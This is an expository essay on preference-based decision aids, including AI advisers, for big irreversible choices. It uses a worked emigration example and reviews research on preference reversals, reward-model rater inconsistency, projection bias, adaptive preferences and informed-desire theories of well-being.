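# Preference-Based Decision Support When Preferences Are Unstable, Information Is Incomplete and Choices Are Irreversible

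## How decision support from preferences works and what it assumes

Preference-based decision support helps people choose by finding out what they prefer and recommending the option that best satisfies those preferences. A decision aid is any tool or adviser that helps a person choose among options, such as a paper worksheet, a film recommender or a chatbot. The method is based on decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine in a choice.

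Preference-based decision support works reasonably well for choosing a film, because tastes in film hold fairly steady over an evening, the viewer has a fair idea what a comedy is like, and a bad choice wastes only two hours. People also use decision aids when considering whether to emigrate, have a child or leave a profession. In these cases, their preferences can change, they may not know what the outcome will be like, and the choice can be hard or impossible to reverse.

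Ana, a hypothetical person, has been offered a job abroad, and if she takes it she loses the right to return. Staying is worth 50 to her. Moving is worth 100 if it goes well and 10 if it goes badly, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. A standard decision aid would recommend that she move, because the expected value of moving is 55. But that advice is worth following only if many assumptions hold.

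### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a judgement that one option or outcome is better than another, all things considered. Some economists have instead defined preference by behaviour, so that a person prefers whatever they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that are distinct from choices and explain them. On this view, a decision aid that only records behaviour has to infer people's judgements from their choices.

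A utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The classical utilitarians used the word to mean an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and economists came to treat preference as the basic notion. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to derive utilities solely from preferences between lotteries.

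Ana's best possible outcome is a move that goes well, and her worst is a move that goes badly. An analyst can assign these any two numbers, such as 100 and 10, as long as the better outcome gets the higher one. The analyst then asks Ana how likely success would have to be for moving and staying to look equally attractive. If she answers four in nine, about 44%, staying gets a value of 50, which is four ninths of the way from 10 to 100.

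Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(move) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55

EU(stay) = 1 × 50 = 50

Moving scores higher because Ana puts the chance of success at 50%, above the 44% at which she would be indifferent. The five-unit lead has no meaning by itself because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Halving every score and adding 20 would change the lead to 47.5 against 45 but leave the advice the same.

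The aid needs the relative distances between outcomes, so a ranking alone is not enough, even though it is the easiest thing to ask a person for. If staying were worth 60, Ana would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the advice would be the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. One set of utilities favours taking it by 5 to 4, while another set with the outcomes in the same order favours leaving it at home by 4.4 to 4.

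### The steps of a decision aid

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes how a person would carry out the procedure alone. The person values each possible outcome of an option, judges how likely each one is, multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. They then do the same for the other options and choose the one with the highest total. A decision aid takes over some or all of that work. In Ana's case it would work as follows.

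1. List the options. Ana has two, moving and staying.
2. Predict the outcomes of each option and their probabilities. The move goes well or badly, at 0.5 each.
3. Elicit her preferences, which means finding them out by asking questions or observing choices.
4. Fit a utility model that reproduces her answers, here 100, 50 and 10.
5. Rank the options by expected utility, 55 over 50.
6. Recommend the top one. Ana should move.

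Real aids do these steps unevenly. A classical questionnaire-style aid is the balance sheet of psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, on which a person lists the pluses and minuses of each option. More formal versions follow Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's multiple-criteria approach, in which the person judges the options separately on criteria such as pay, family and work, and the analyst combines those judgements into one ranking.

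In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit retells a story about the balance sheet that fits Ana's case fairly well. Phoebe Ellsworth was using it to decide whether to accept a post at another university. Halfway through, she found it "not coming out right" and started looking for pluses to put on the other side. This could be read as cheating or as a sign that she already had a preference missing from the worksheet, and the worksheet can't show which reading is correct.

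Villiger describes how Netflix's recommendation algorithm goes through thousands of films, predicts which ones will suit a viewer, and shows a percentage match. It bases these predictions on the viewer's earlier choices, without asking the viewer anything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers of recommenders often assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding.

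Inferring utilities from choices requires a model of how people choose. The most common one in machine learning makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and when β is large the person almost never errs. With β at 0.1 on Ana's scale, she would choose to move about 62% of the time. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of what she prefers, and the method needs many. Film viewers make many choices, but hardly anyone emigrates for good more than once or twice.

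A language-model adviser such as ChatGPT covers more of the steps. Ana can describe her situation in her own words, and the model can suggest options she had missed, look up how such moves tend to turn out and find accounts by people who made them. Villiger adds that the conversation may prompt her to work out what she wants, much as talking to a friend might. She expresses her preferences loosely during the conversation, usually without anyone writing down a utility.

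A chatbot adviser still relies on a fitted preference model. Developers commonly fit a formula, called a reward function, to people's judgements of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such methods typically pool the judgements of many people. The preferences built into the adviser are therefore mostly other people's, and Ana's enter only through what she types.

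*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI adviser that may misidentify the available options before it ranks them. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. The paper also proves that, in general, a record of recommendations does not identify a single preference ranking. An adviser could therefore have agreed with Ana every time so far and still rank options in a way she would reject.

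### Well-being and advice

Two claims could justify advising people according to their preferences, and they are easy to confuse. The well-being claim is that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes their life go well. The advice claim is that an adviser should be guided by a person's preferences, whatever a good life consists of.

In philosophy, well-being is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into hedonist theories, which base well-being on pleasure and pain; desire theories; and objective list theories, which hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The well-being claim is a desire theory.

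The main reason to believe that satisfying Ana's preferences makes her better off is that what is good for her ought to have some connection with what she cares about. If someone else's list of goods includes public recognition, but Ana doesn't care about it and never would, it is hard to see how getting it would improve her life. But people also want things by mistake. Ana might want the job because she thinks the firm is sound when it is about to fail. For reasons like this, few philosophers defend the view that satisfying any preference makes a person better off. Refined versions of the view tend to count only preferences that would survive better information or reflection, and questionnaires don't collect those.

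The advice claim needs no theory of well-being, and its main support is respect for persons. An adviser who overrides Ana's view of her life for her own good treats her as less than competent to run it. In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue similarly that government policies meant to improve well-being should not presuppose any theory of it. Such policies should promote what their beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. Haybron and Tiberius restrict this to the values people hold about their own well-being and explicitly exclude mere preferences, so their argument supports less than a typical recommender would need. Cass Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* takes a related position on grounds of humility. It adopts a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices, though such a presumption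 can be overridden.

Suppose Ana wants to stay in the country because her father needs care, but thinks her own life would go better abroad. An adviser who helps her stay respects her preference but, by her own account, does not maximise her well-being. A hedonist could approve of that advice without believing that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. A critic will reply that no adviser stays neutral for long, because deciding which of Ana's wishes should count requires some view of what is good for her. This objection is strongest when her wishes conflict or change. If well-being consists in satisfying preferences, a change in Ana's preferences changes what is good for her, but if the claim is only that advice should follow her preferences, the adviser is left with conflicting instructions from her earlier and later preferences.

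### The three assumptions

Expected utility assumes that Ana can compare the options, a condition decision theorists call completeness. Using it to advise her requires three more assumptions, each needed for a different part of the procedure.

The aid assumes that Ana's preferences are stable, meaning that she ranks the outcomes in the same order, and with the same relative strengths, whenever anyone asks, from the day of the questionnaire through the years in which she lives with the result. Eliciting preferences and fitting a model depend on this assumption because the aid treats answers given on one day as facts about the person who will live with the choice. Framing effects, where a change of wording changes the answer, already cast doubt on this assumption. Even a modest shift in preferences can change which option is better. If Ana came to value a successful move at 80 (assuming her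 earlier and later numbers share a scale), moving would be worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45, and she should have stayed.

The full-information assumption is that the list contains every available option and every outcome that matters, the probabilities are the ones the evidence supports, and Ana knows enough about each outcome to say how much she would value it. The assumption allows for risk, since she needs to know only how likely the move is to go well, not whether it will. The list of options, the predicted outcomes and Ana's answers in the elicitation all depend on it. If the chance of success is 40%, the move is worth 46 and the advice reverses. The advice would also reverse if the list included working from home, an arrangement worth 60 to her that her employer would have allowed but nobody thought to ask about. This second failure is unawareness, which means not having thought of an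 option or outcome at all, as opposed to being unsure of its probability.

Decision support assumes that choices are reversible, meaning that Ana can undo hers at a loss she can bear. The formula does not need this assumption, since a utility can already include the loss of the right to return, which is partly why a bad move is worth only 10. The assumption supports the final step, in which the aid recommends acting now on a ranking that may be wrong. If Ana could come home freely, a failed move would leave her roughly where she started, at about 50. Moving would then be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 and would beat staying at any chance of success above zero, so an inaccurate forecast would do her little harm. If she cannot return, the recommendation depends on whether her chance of success is above or below 44%, and few people could estimate the prospects of their own emigration that precisely.

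Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related criticism of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They argue that aligning a system with one person through a reward function assumes that the person's preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. They think the practice is defensible for narrow tasks, which seems right, because all three assumptions are close enough to true when choosing a film.

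### Big decisions

In *Difficult Choices* (2007), Ullmann-Margalit argued that no choice is difficult in principle within rational choice theory, because the chooser only has to maximise some value, which can at most be hard to calculate. Ana's calculation took two lines, but she would probably still find the choice difficult.

Ullmann-Margalit argues that decision theory applies only to middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Small decisions include taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones, where a person has no reason to prefer any of them and simply picks. She called the large decisions "opting". *Opting* (1984/85), her first account of them, gives them four features.

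Opting is transformative, meaning that the choice is likely to change the person's beliefs and utilities abruptly, whereas ordinary life changes them gradually. It is irrevocable because going back is impossible or prohibitively expensive, and even a person who could physically return would not return as the person who left. The person chooses knowingly, believing both that there is a real choice between viable alternatives and that the choice is transformative and final. Afterwards, the person keeps comparing the life they have with the one they turned down.

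The third feature distinguishes opting from converting and drifting. Someone who converts feels compelled and sees no alternative. Someone who drifts makes a series of small decisions, such as staying abroad for one more year and then another, and notices only afterwards that they added up to a big one.

If living abroad would change what Ana cares about, her case has all four features and all three assumptions fail. The transformation means her preferences are not stable. She also lacks much of the information she needs, because she cannot tell in advance how the person she becomes will see things. Since the choice is irrevocable, she cannot correct a mistake. The shadow of the refused job makes even the 50 for staying, which looked like the safest number, less reliable, because life at home after refusing is not quite the life she had before the offer. She knows all this while answering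 the questionnaire, so she has reason to doubt her own answers.

Ullmann-Margalit claims that opting changes the way a person comes to assign values, so nobody can compute the new values from the old and include them in the model. She sees this as a deeper change than the updating of beliefs, for which decision theorists have rules that derive new probabilities from the old ones and new evidence. She mentions a man who put off having children because he did not want to turn into the boring sort of parent his friends had become. He had a child, became exactly that, and was happy. When the question is whether he chose rightly, she responds by asking who is asking and on whose behalf.

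It is unclear how many real decisions reach that depth. Ullmann-Margalit describes her examples, which include defectors from the Eastern bloc and the Zionist pioneers of the 1920s, as tentative, and she has no data on how much such people changed. Psychologists have since studied similar decisions. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the researcher Shahar Hechtlinger names moving to another country and making a big career change among the choices that can change what it is like to be you. A Neuroscience News summary of research on such decisions lists conflicting values, anticipated changes of self, uncertainty about the experience and difficulty of reversal among the things that make them hard. These overlap heavily with Ullmann-Margalit's list, though a decision can be hard in only one of these ways.

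Ullmann-Margalit came to think that people make their most fundamental choices without appeal to reasons, because reasons depend on a framework of values and cannot justify that framework. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) accepts that people often choose this way but denies that they must. She argues that people revise their values when the consequences turn out badly, somewhat as scientists revise theories, and that these values are not a deductive system with fixed axioms. This is the more believable picture of how people change their minds. But it is little help to Ana's decision aid, which has to produce its ranking before any of the consequences are known.

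Ullmann-Margalit did see one reasonable way to make such a decision an ordinary one, which is to take it in small, reversible steps. In her example, which is close to Ana's case, someone offered an academic chair in an unfamiliar country might first negotiate a term of teaching there, then a year with the family. Ana can't do this, because she would lose the right to return if she went at all.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, extends the account to AI advisers. Ji argues that assistance normally serves a goal or life plan that a person already has, while someone facing a decision like Ana's may still be forming one. A ranked list can then make the decision look more settled than it is. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It places the problem early in the procedure, at elicitation, when Ana has to state preferences she may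 not yet have.

The next sections cover the aid's work in roughly that order: eliciting preferences, supplying information, valuing outcomes, weighing earlier and later selves, ranking options, and timing the choice. Later sections cover the aid's effect on the person it advises, the evidence on how people use AI advice for major decisions, and patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

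## Whether people have stable preferences to report

Suppose Ana tells a decision aid in March that she would rather move than stay, and in June that she would rather stay. The aid is supposed to satisfy her preferences, but it now has two conflicting reports of them. What it should do next depends on why her answer changed.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

Her answer may have changed because of noise, such as tiredness or a lapse of attention. Moving and staying are close for her, at 55 against 50, so a small error could change her answer. The wording or context could also explain the change, if the aid's March question was about what she would gain by leaving and its June question was about what she would lose. She may also have new information, for instance that the firm is losing customers, which makes success less likely. The remaining possibility is value change, a change in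 what she basically cares about. If her career matters less to her than it did, even a successful move is worth less to her.

An adviser should treat these cases differently. If the cause is noise, it makes sense to ask several times and use the most common answer. If the cause is wording, neither answer has priority, and the adviser should try several versions of the question. If she has new information, the June answer replaces the March one. If her values have changed, both answers were correct when she gave them, and the adviser has to decide whether to follow her March values or her June values, a problem for a later section.

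Ana's choices alone don't show which case applies, because in all four she chooses to move and then chooses to stay. A longer record can show whether she flips back and forth, which could come from noise or varying questions, or makes a lasting switch, which could come from new information or new values. Information and values are especially hard to separate because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. Ana's June choice shows that her expected utility for moving has dropped below 50, but either a lower probability or a lower utility could have caused the drop. To find out which, the aid has to ask her how likely she thinks success is or what her reasons are.

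The categories also overlap. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), describe an outgoing person who no longer wants any company after a letter brings news of a death. Learning which lottery ticket has won gives a person who already wants money a reason to prefer that ticket. The letter also provides information, but it changes what the person wants without giving them any such reason to think less of parties.

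### Preferences built while answering

The discussion so far assumes that Ana had a preference in March, which her answer reported well or badly. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no preference to report and instead construct one while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. He was thinking of complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, careers and surgical treatments, which are also the ones people are most likely to want help with.

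The main evidence against stable preferences is the preference reversal, in which a person ranks two options in opposite orders when asked two questions that should be equivalent. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found reversals in three experiments. To test whether reversals would also occur outside the laboratory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who staked their own money.

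The players first chose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, such as an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a small chance of a larger win, such as a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both of these bets are worth 9 chips on average. Later the players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Under the selling procedure, players did best by naming the price they really thought the bet was worth.

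A player who prefers the likely win should also put the higher price on it. These are the results for the favourable bets, across 53 completed games:

| | Priced the likely win higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely win (229 times) | 44 | 185 |
| Chose the long shot (255 times) | 25 | 230 |

When players chose the likely win, they later priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the likely win higher, occurred only 10% of the time. Careless answering alone probably wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern, so most of the reversals seem to depend on whether players were asked to choose a bet or price it.

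Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the pattern by how people arrive at a price. A player starts from the amount to be won, since it is already in chips, then adjusts downwards for the odds, but not far enough, and so overprices the long shot. When choosing, the player has no price to work out and pays more attention to the odds. Later work that Slovic reviews supports this account. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass.

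Economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designed a study to remove them all, but the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This suggests that people can learn to give consistent answers if they are repeatedly corrected, but someone deciding whether to emigrate permanently gets no such practice.

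Reversals also occur without gambling. In a study of road safety that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others did a matching task, in which they saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important consideration more weight when they choose than when they match. Ana's aid also used matching, since her 50 for staying came from a question about how likely success would have to be for the two options to look equal. A direct choice could have given a different ranking, and decision theory has no rule for which of the two to believe.

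People do have some preferences before anyone asks. Most players who chose the long shot also priced it higher, and nobody needs to construct a preference for winning money over losing it. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic still wrote of an underlying system of values that poor strategies fail to express. A reasonable reading is that people have firm preferences about some considerations but no fixed rate for trading them against each other, and the question determines the rate they use. Ana may be sure that she wants both a better career and to be near her family, but have no settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other.

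If people construct their preferences when asked about them, finding out what someone prefers partly means helping them decide. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should act as architects, who help people build a defensible set of values, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. An adviser in this role has more influence over the result than the word "elicitation" suggests.

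### From comparisons to a utility model

Since people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either, many aids collect pairwise comparisons and work out the numbers afterwards. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It gives each option a score u and assumes that

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = u(A) − u(B)

where P is a probability and ln the natural logarithm. This is the choice rule from the previous section applied to two options. If Ana picks job A over job B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's score is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. If she also picks B over C three times out of four, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, which is 90%, even if she has never compared them.

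Options usually have several features, such as a job's pay, hours and distance from home, so an analyst often writes each option's score as a weighted sum of its features. A computer then searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable. The aid can use these weights to score options the person has never seen.

The model treats all inconsistency as randomness between options of similar value. Suppose Ana picks moving ten times out of ten in March and staying ten times out of ten in June. When the model is fitted to all twenty answers, it gives both options the same score, which implies that she is indifferent, although she had a clear preference in both months.

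In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers of this kind change over periods of up to two weeks. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the life years the transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with their layouts shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

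On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answering by coin toss would give a rate of only about 35%, because the more frequent answer counts as the usual one, so 20% is a lot. Answers changed least when almost every feature favoured the same patient and most when the features conflicted. People who took longer over their answers also changed them more, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

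Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and looked at how the models changed. They found signs of two mechanisms, simplification and random variation. The first appeared in the participants with steadier answers, about half the total, who relied more and more on the features they considered most important. The second appeared in another 153 people, whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. These people kept using many features but shifted the weight between them from session to session.

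People may have simplified because they got tired and took shortcuts, in which case an aid should trust their early answers, or because they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. The researchers could not tell which from the choices, even with hundreds of answers from one person, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help, but the experiment described next gives grounds for doubting stated reasons too.

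Unstable answers also made the participants harder to predict. For models trained on each person's own answers, error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because random variation can't be predicted. But in three of four tests, the models also made more errors for the least stable group as more time passed since training, which is better evidence that something was drifting. Steady noise would not cause that increase, but growing fatigue might.

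The figures probably understate how unstable preferences are in big decisions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, about two thirds completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious. Two weeks is also short compared with the years Ana would live with her choice.

### Choice blindness in people who rate AI answers

AI developers use the Bradley-Terry model at scale to fit reward functions to paid raters' comparisons of chatbot answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly such raters hold their judgements. It used choice blindness, a technique from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

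Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better AI answer in 20 pairs. On some trials, a new page then showed the answer they had picked and asked them to justify their choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants pointed out the swap in 9% of these trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

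The 9% is a strict count, because it treats participants who noticed a swap but said nothing as having missed it. By a looser standard, which included a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants had some awareness of the swaps. Some people also wrote justifications that fitted their original answer, so they must have remembered something of it.

Wu takes the result to challenge the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states. It suggests that many of these judgements are too shallow for the rater to recognise a moment later, and that a written justification is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. But in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers and the label is the rater's original click, so the 91% is not an error rate for training data. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give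 50%, which is a more direct sign of a problem with the training data.

To measure the effect of bad labels, Wu deliberately reversed some of them and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. But reversing 10% reduced accuracy in picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point. Developers usually check accuracy, which tests only whether the ranking is right. The gaps between scores represent how much better one answer is than another, and Ana's case showed that advice can depend on those gaps even when the ranking stays the same.

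Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in score nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% that were furthest apart left it largely intact. Human judgements are probably least steady on close pairs, as they were in the kidney study, so errors in real data are likely to fall on the pairs where they do the most harm.

### How well people foresee their own change

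An aid could handle changing preferences if people could predict how theirs would change. Ana could then report what a successful move would be worth to her in ten years. The best-known evidence that people are bad at predicting this is *The end of history illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68.

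In the part on personality, participants first filled in a questionnaire about themselves as they were. Some then filled it in as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the change that people of one age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little.

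The main criticism is that the study relied on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had no data on how much anyone had actually changed. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, a gap between remembered and predicted change would appear even if their predictions were accurate.

A single prediction can also hide how much someone expects to change. Suppose a person scores 50 for extraversion and thinks that in ten years the score is equally likely to be 35 or 65. Their best single prediction is 50, which looks like a forecast of no change even though they expect to change by 15 points.

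Studies that follow the same people over time do not rely on memory, but they have not settled the question. In a long-running sample of American adults, most people either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. The illusion reappears in the same data when the size of each person's change is measured without its direction. Busseri and Harris (2020) trace the disagreement to this difference between directional and absolute change. It seems likely that people are not badly wrong about which way they will change on average, but underestimate how far they might move. Life satisfaction is not a preference, so applying these findings to Ana's values requires a further assumption.

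The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described a related error in 2003, which they called projection bias. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far they will go, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food for the week. In their model, a person's forecast is a mixture of future and present tastes:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × actual future utility + α × utility by present tastes

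At α = 0 the forecast is correct, and at α = 1 the person expects to keep feeling exactly as they do now. Suppose a successful move is worth 100 to Ana today but will be worth only 80 once she has lived abroad for some years, and her α is 0.6. She will predict 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 92. Moving then looks worth 51, slightly more than staying, but by her later tastes it is worth only 45. Asking her to imagine her future self has moved her prediction in the right direction, but not far enough to change the advice.

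Projection bias is easier to test than the end-of-history illusion because it also applies to tastes that change within hours or days, so researchers can compare a forecast with what happens next. In one study of catalogue orders, people who bought winter clothing on unusually cold days were more likely to return it. Ana's preferences would take years to change, and she couldn't return her purchase.

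### Whether basic values change at all

Some economists would deny that people's answers change because their values do. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes are the same for everyone and never change, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in information or circumstances. They applied this to heroin addiction, an apparent counterexample. On their account, users take heroin to produce euphoria. Past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so they need more heroin, but their basic liking for euphoria doesn't change. They explained fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which different clothes satisfy in different years.

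They could describe Ana in the same way. She has always wanted to belong somewhere, and between March and June she learned that home gives her more of that than she had thought. If every case were like this, an aid would never have to choose between a person's old and new values. It would only have to identify the person's basic wants and keep its facts up to date.

Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a change can be described this way without the description being true. Heroin alters the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug never altered any basic ones. The Stigler and Becker approach also becomes complicated, because it requires hidden wants, and beliefs about how to satisfy them, for every change of taste. Those assumptions can be as arbitrary as saying that the taste changed. They do accept that it is also easy to assume too readily that preferences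 have changed, since such a change could explain almost anything. Both approaches may fit the same behaviour equally well, so choices alone will not settle the dispute. It seems more plausible that basic values do change, though probably less often than people's answers do.

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives a more everyday example. A smoker decides that health and peace with her friends matter more than cigarettes, and quits. At first she still craves cigarettes and would smoke if it weren't for the consequences. After some months the craving has turned into dislike, and she wouldn't want a cigarette even if it were harmless. She quit because of what she believed about smoking, but the later dislike came from habit, without any new belief or deliberation.

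If preferences can change without new information, decision theorists need rules for how they change. In Sven Ove Hansson's model, when one of a person's preferences changes, the others change only as much as is needed to keep them all consistent. If Ana comes to prefer staying to moving, and she already preferred moving to a transfer within her own country, she must now prefer staying to the transfer as well, but her views on pay and working hours can stand. A decision aid could use the model to work out which of her old answers to keep. The model does not explain why the first preference changed.

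A theory by Franz Dietrich and Christian List offers an explanation. A person has a fixed ranking of sets of reasons, but only some reasons motivate them at a given time. If Ana is thinking only about her career prospects, she prefers moving. Once being near her family also matters to her, the same ranking can lead her to prefer staying. This may be a good model of wording effects, since a question can bring a reason to mind. But Strohmaier and Messerli object that the theory leaves out the deepest changes, because the ranking itself never changes. If Ana's ranking counted a better career as an advantage and living near her family as a drawback, she could never come to prefer staying, whichever of these was on her mind. Yet real people sometimes come to value a closeness they used to dislike.

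Their own proposal adds a measure of commitment, meaning how intense an experience it would take to change a preference. Two medical students may prefer medicine to physics by the same amount and witness the same patient's death, yet only one switches to physics. Commitment differs from strength, since a fickle lover's strong preference does not last, while most people's preference for $1,010 over $1,000 is weak but hardly anything would reverse it. The theory is still a sketch, and nobody has an established way to measure commitment. But it identifies a gap in Ana's model, where her 100 for a successful move represents only how strongly she wants it. An aid would also need information about how easily life abroad could change that preference.

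### Adaptive preferences

Even a stable preference may be a poor guide to what is good for someone. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously lowering their opinion of what they can't have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, which he thought could be rational, and from learning. Someone who has tried two ways of life and come to prefer one will usually go on preferring it, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available.

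The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptation to argue against judging people's lives by whether they get what they want. Sen pointed out that people who have long been poor or oppressed often limit their desires to what seems possible, so they can appear to be doing well when judged by whether their preferences are satisfied. Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in rural India who had felt no anger about their condition until a government programme came to their area, because they had known no other way of life. Both concluded that a better measure is what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy and get an education.

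This is hard to apply without dismissing every preference one finds surprising. Many disabled people rate their lives as highly as anyone else does, and outsiders have sometimes dismissed these ratings as adaptation when they may be correct. Adjusting one's wants can also be wise. Slovic quotes the Talmud's saying that whoever is content with their portion is rich. So before discounting a preference because it fits someone's circumstances, one would need evidence about how it came to fit and whether the person would endorse it after seeing real alternatives.

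Suppose Ana grew up believing that people from her town do not get jobs abroad, and part of the 50 she gives to staying comes from that belief. She might give the same number every time, however the aid worded the question, so the tests for noise and wording would not detect the belief's influence. Elster's test would be to make the option available and see whether her preference changes. The offer she now has partly does this, but she might have to move abroad to find out how she would feel about living there, and then she could not come back.

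## Deciding with missing information

Ana might rank moving above staying because she is mistaken about the facts. Philosophers usually deal with this by asking what she would prefer if she knew everything relevant, and several have defined a person's good in terms of these informed preferences. A decision aid built on their accounts would try to satisfy Ana's informed preferences, which may differ from the ones she reports.

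### The ideal adviser

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that something is good if a person would still desire it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a process in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect their desires, without being told what to value. These facts come from the accepted science of the day, publicly available evidence and logic.

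Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turned the informed self into an adviser. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

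The informed self has to advise the actual person, because what it wants for itself may be of no use to them. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. The informed self already knows the times, so it has no wish to look them up, but it can still want the actual person to do so.

Most of the objections concern how much the adviser must know. To compare a life abroad with a life at home, it must know what each would be like for Ana, and she may be able to learn some of that only by living it, as the next section discusses. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 article, argued that no single person could hold all this knowledge at once.

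Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts choosing between ways of living with choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, so the same person can try liquorice and peach and compare them. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

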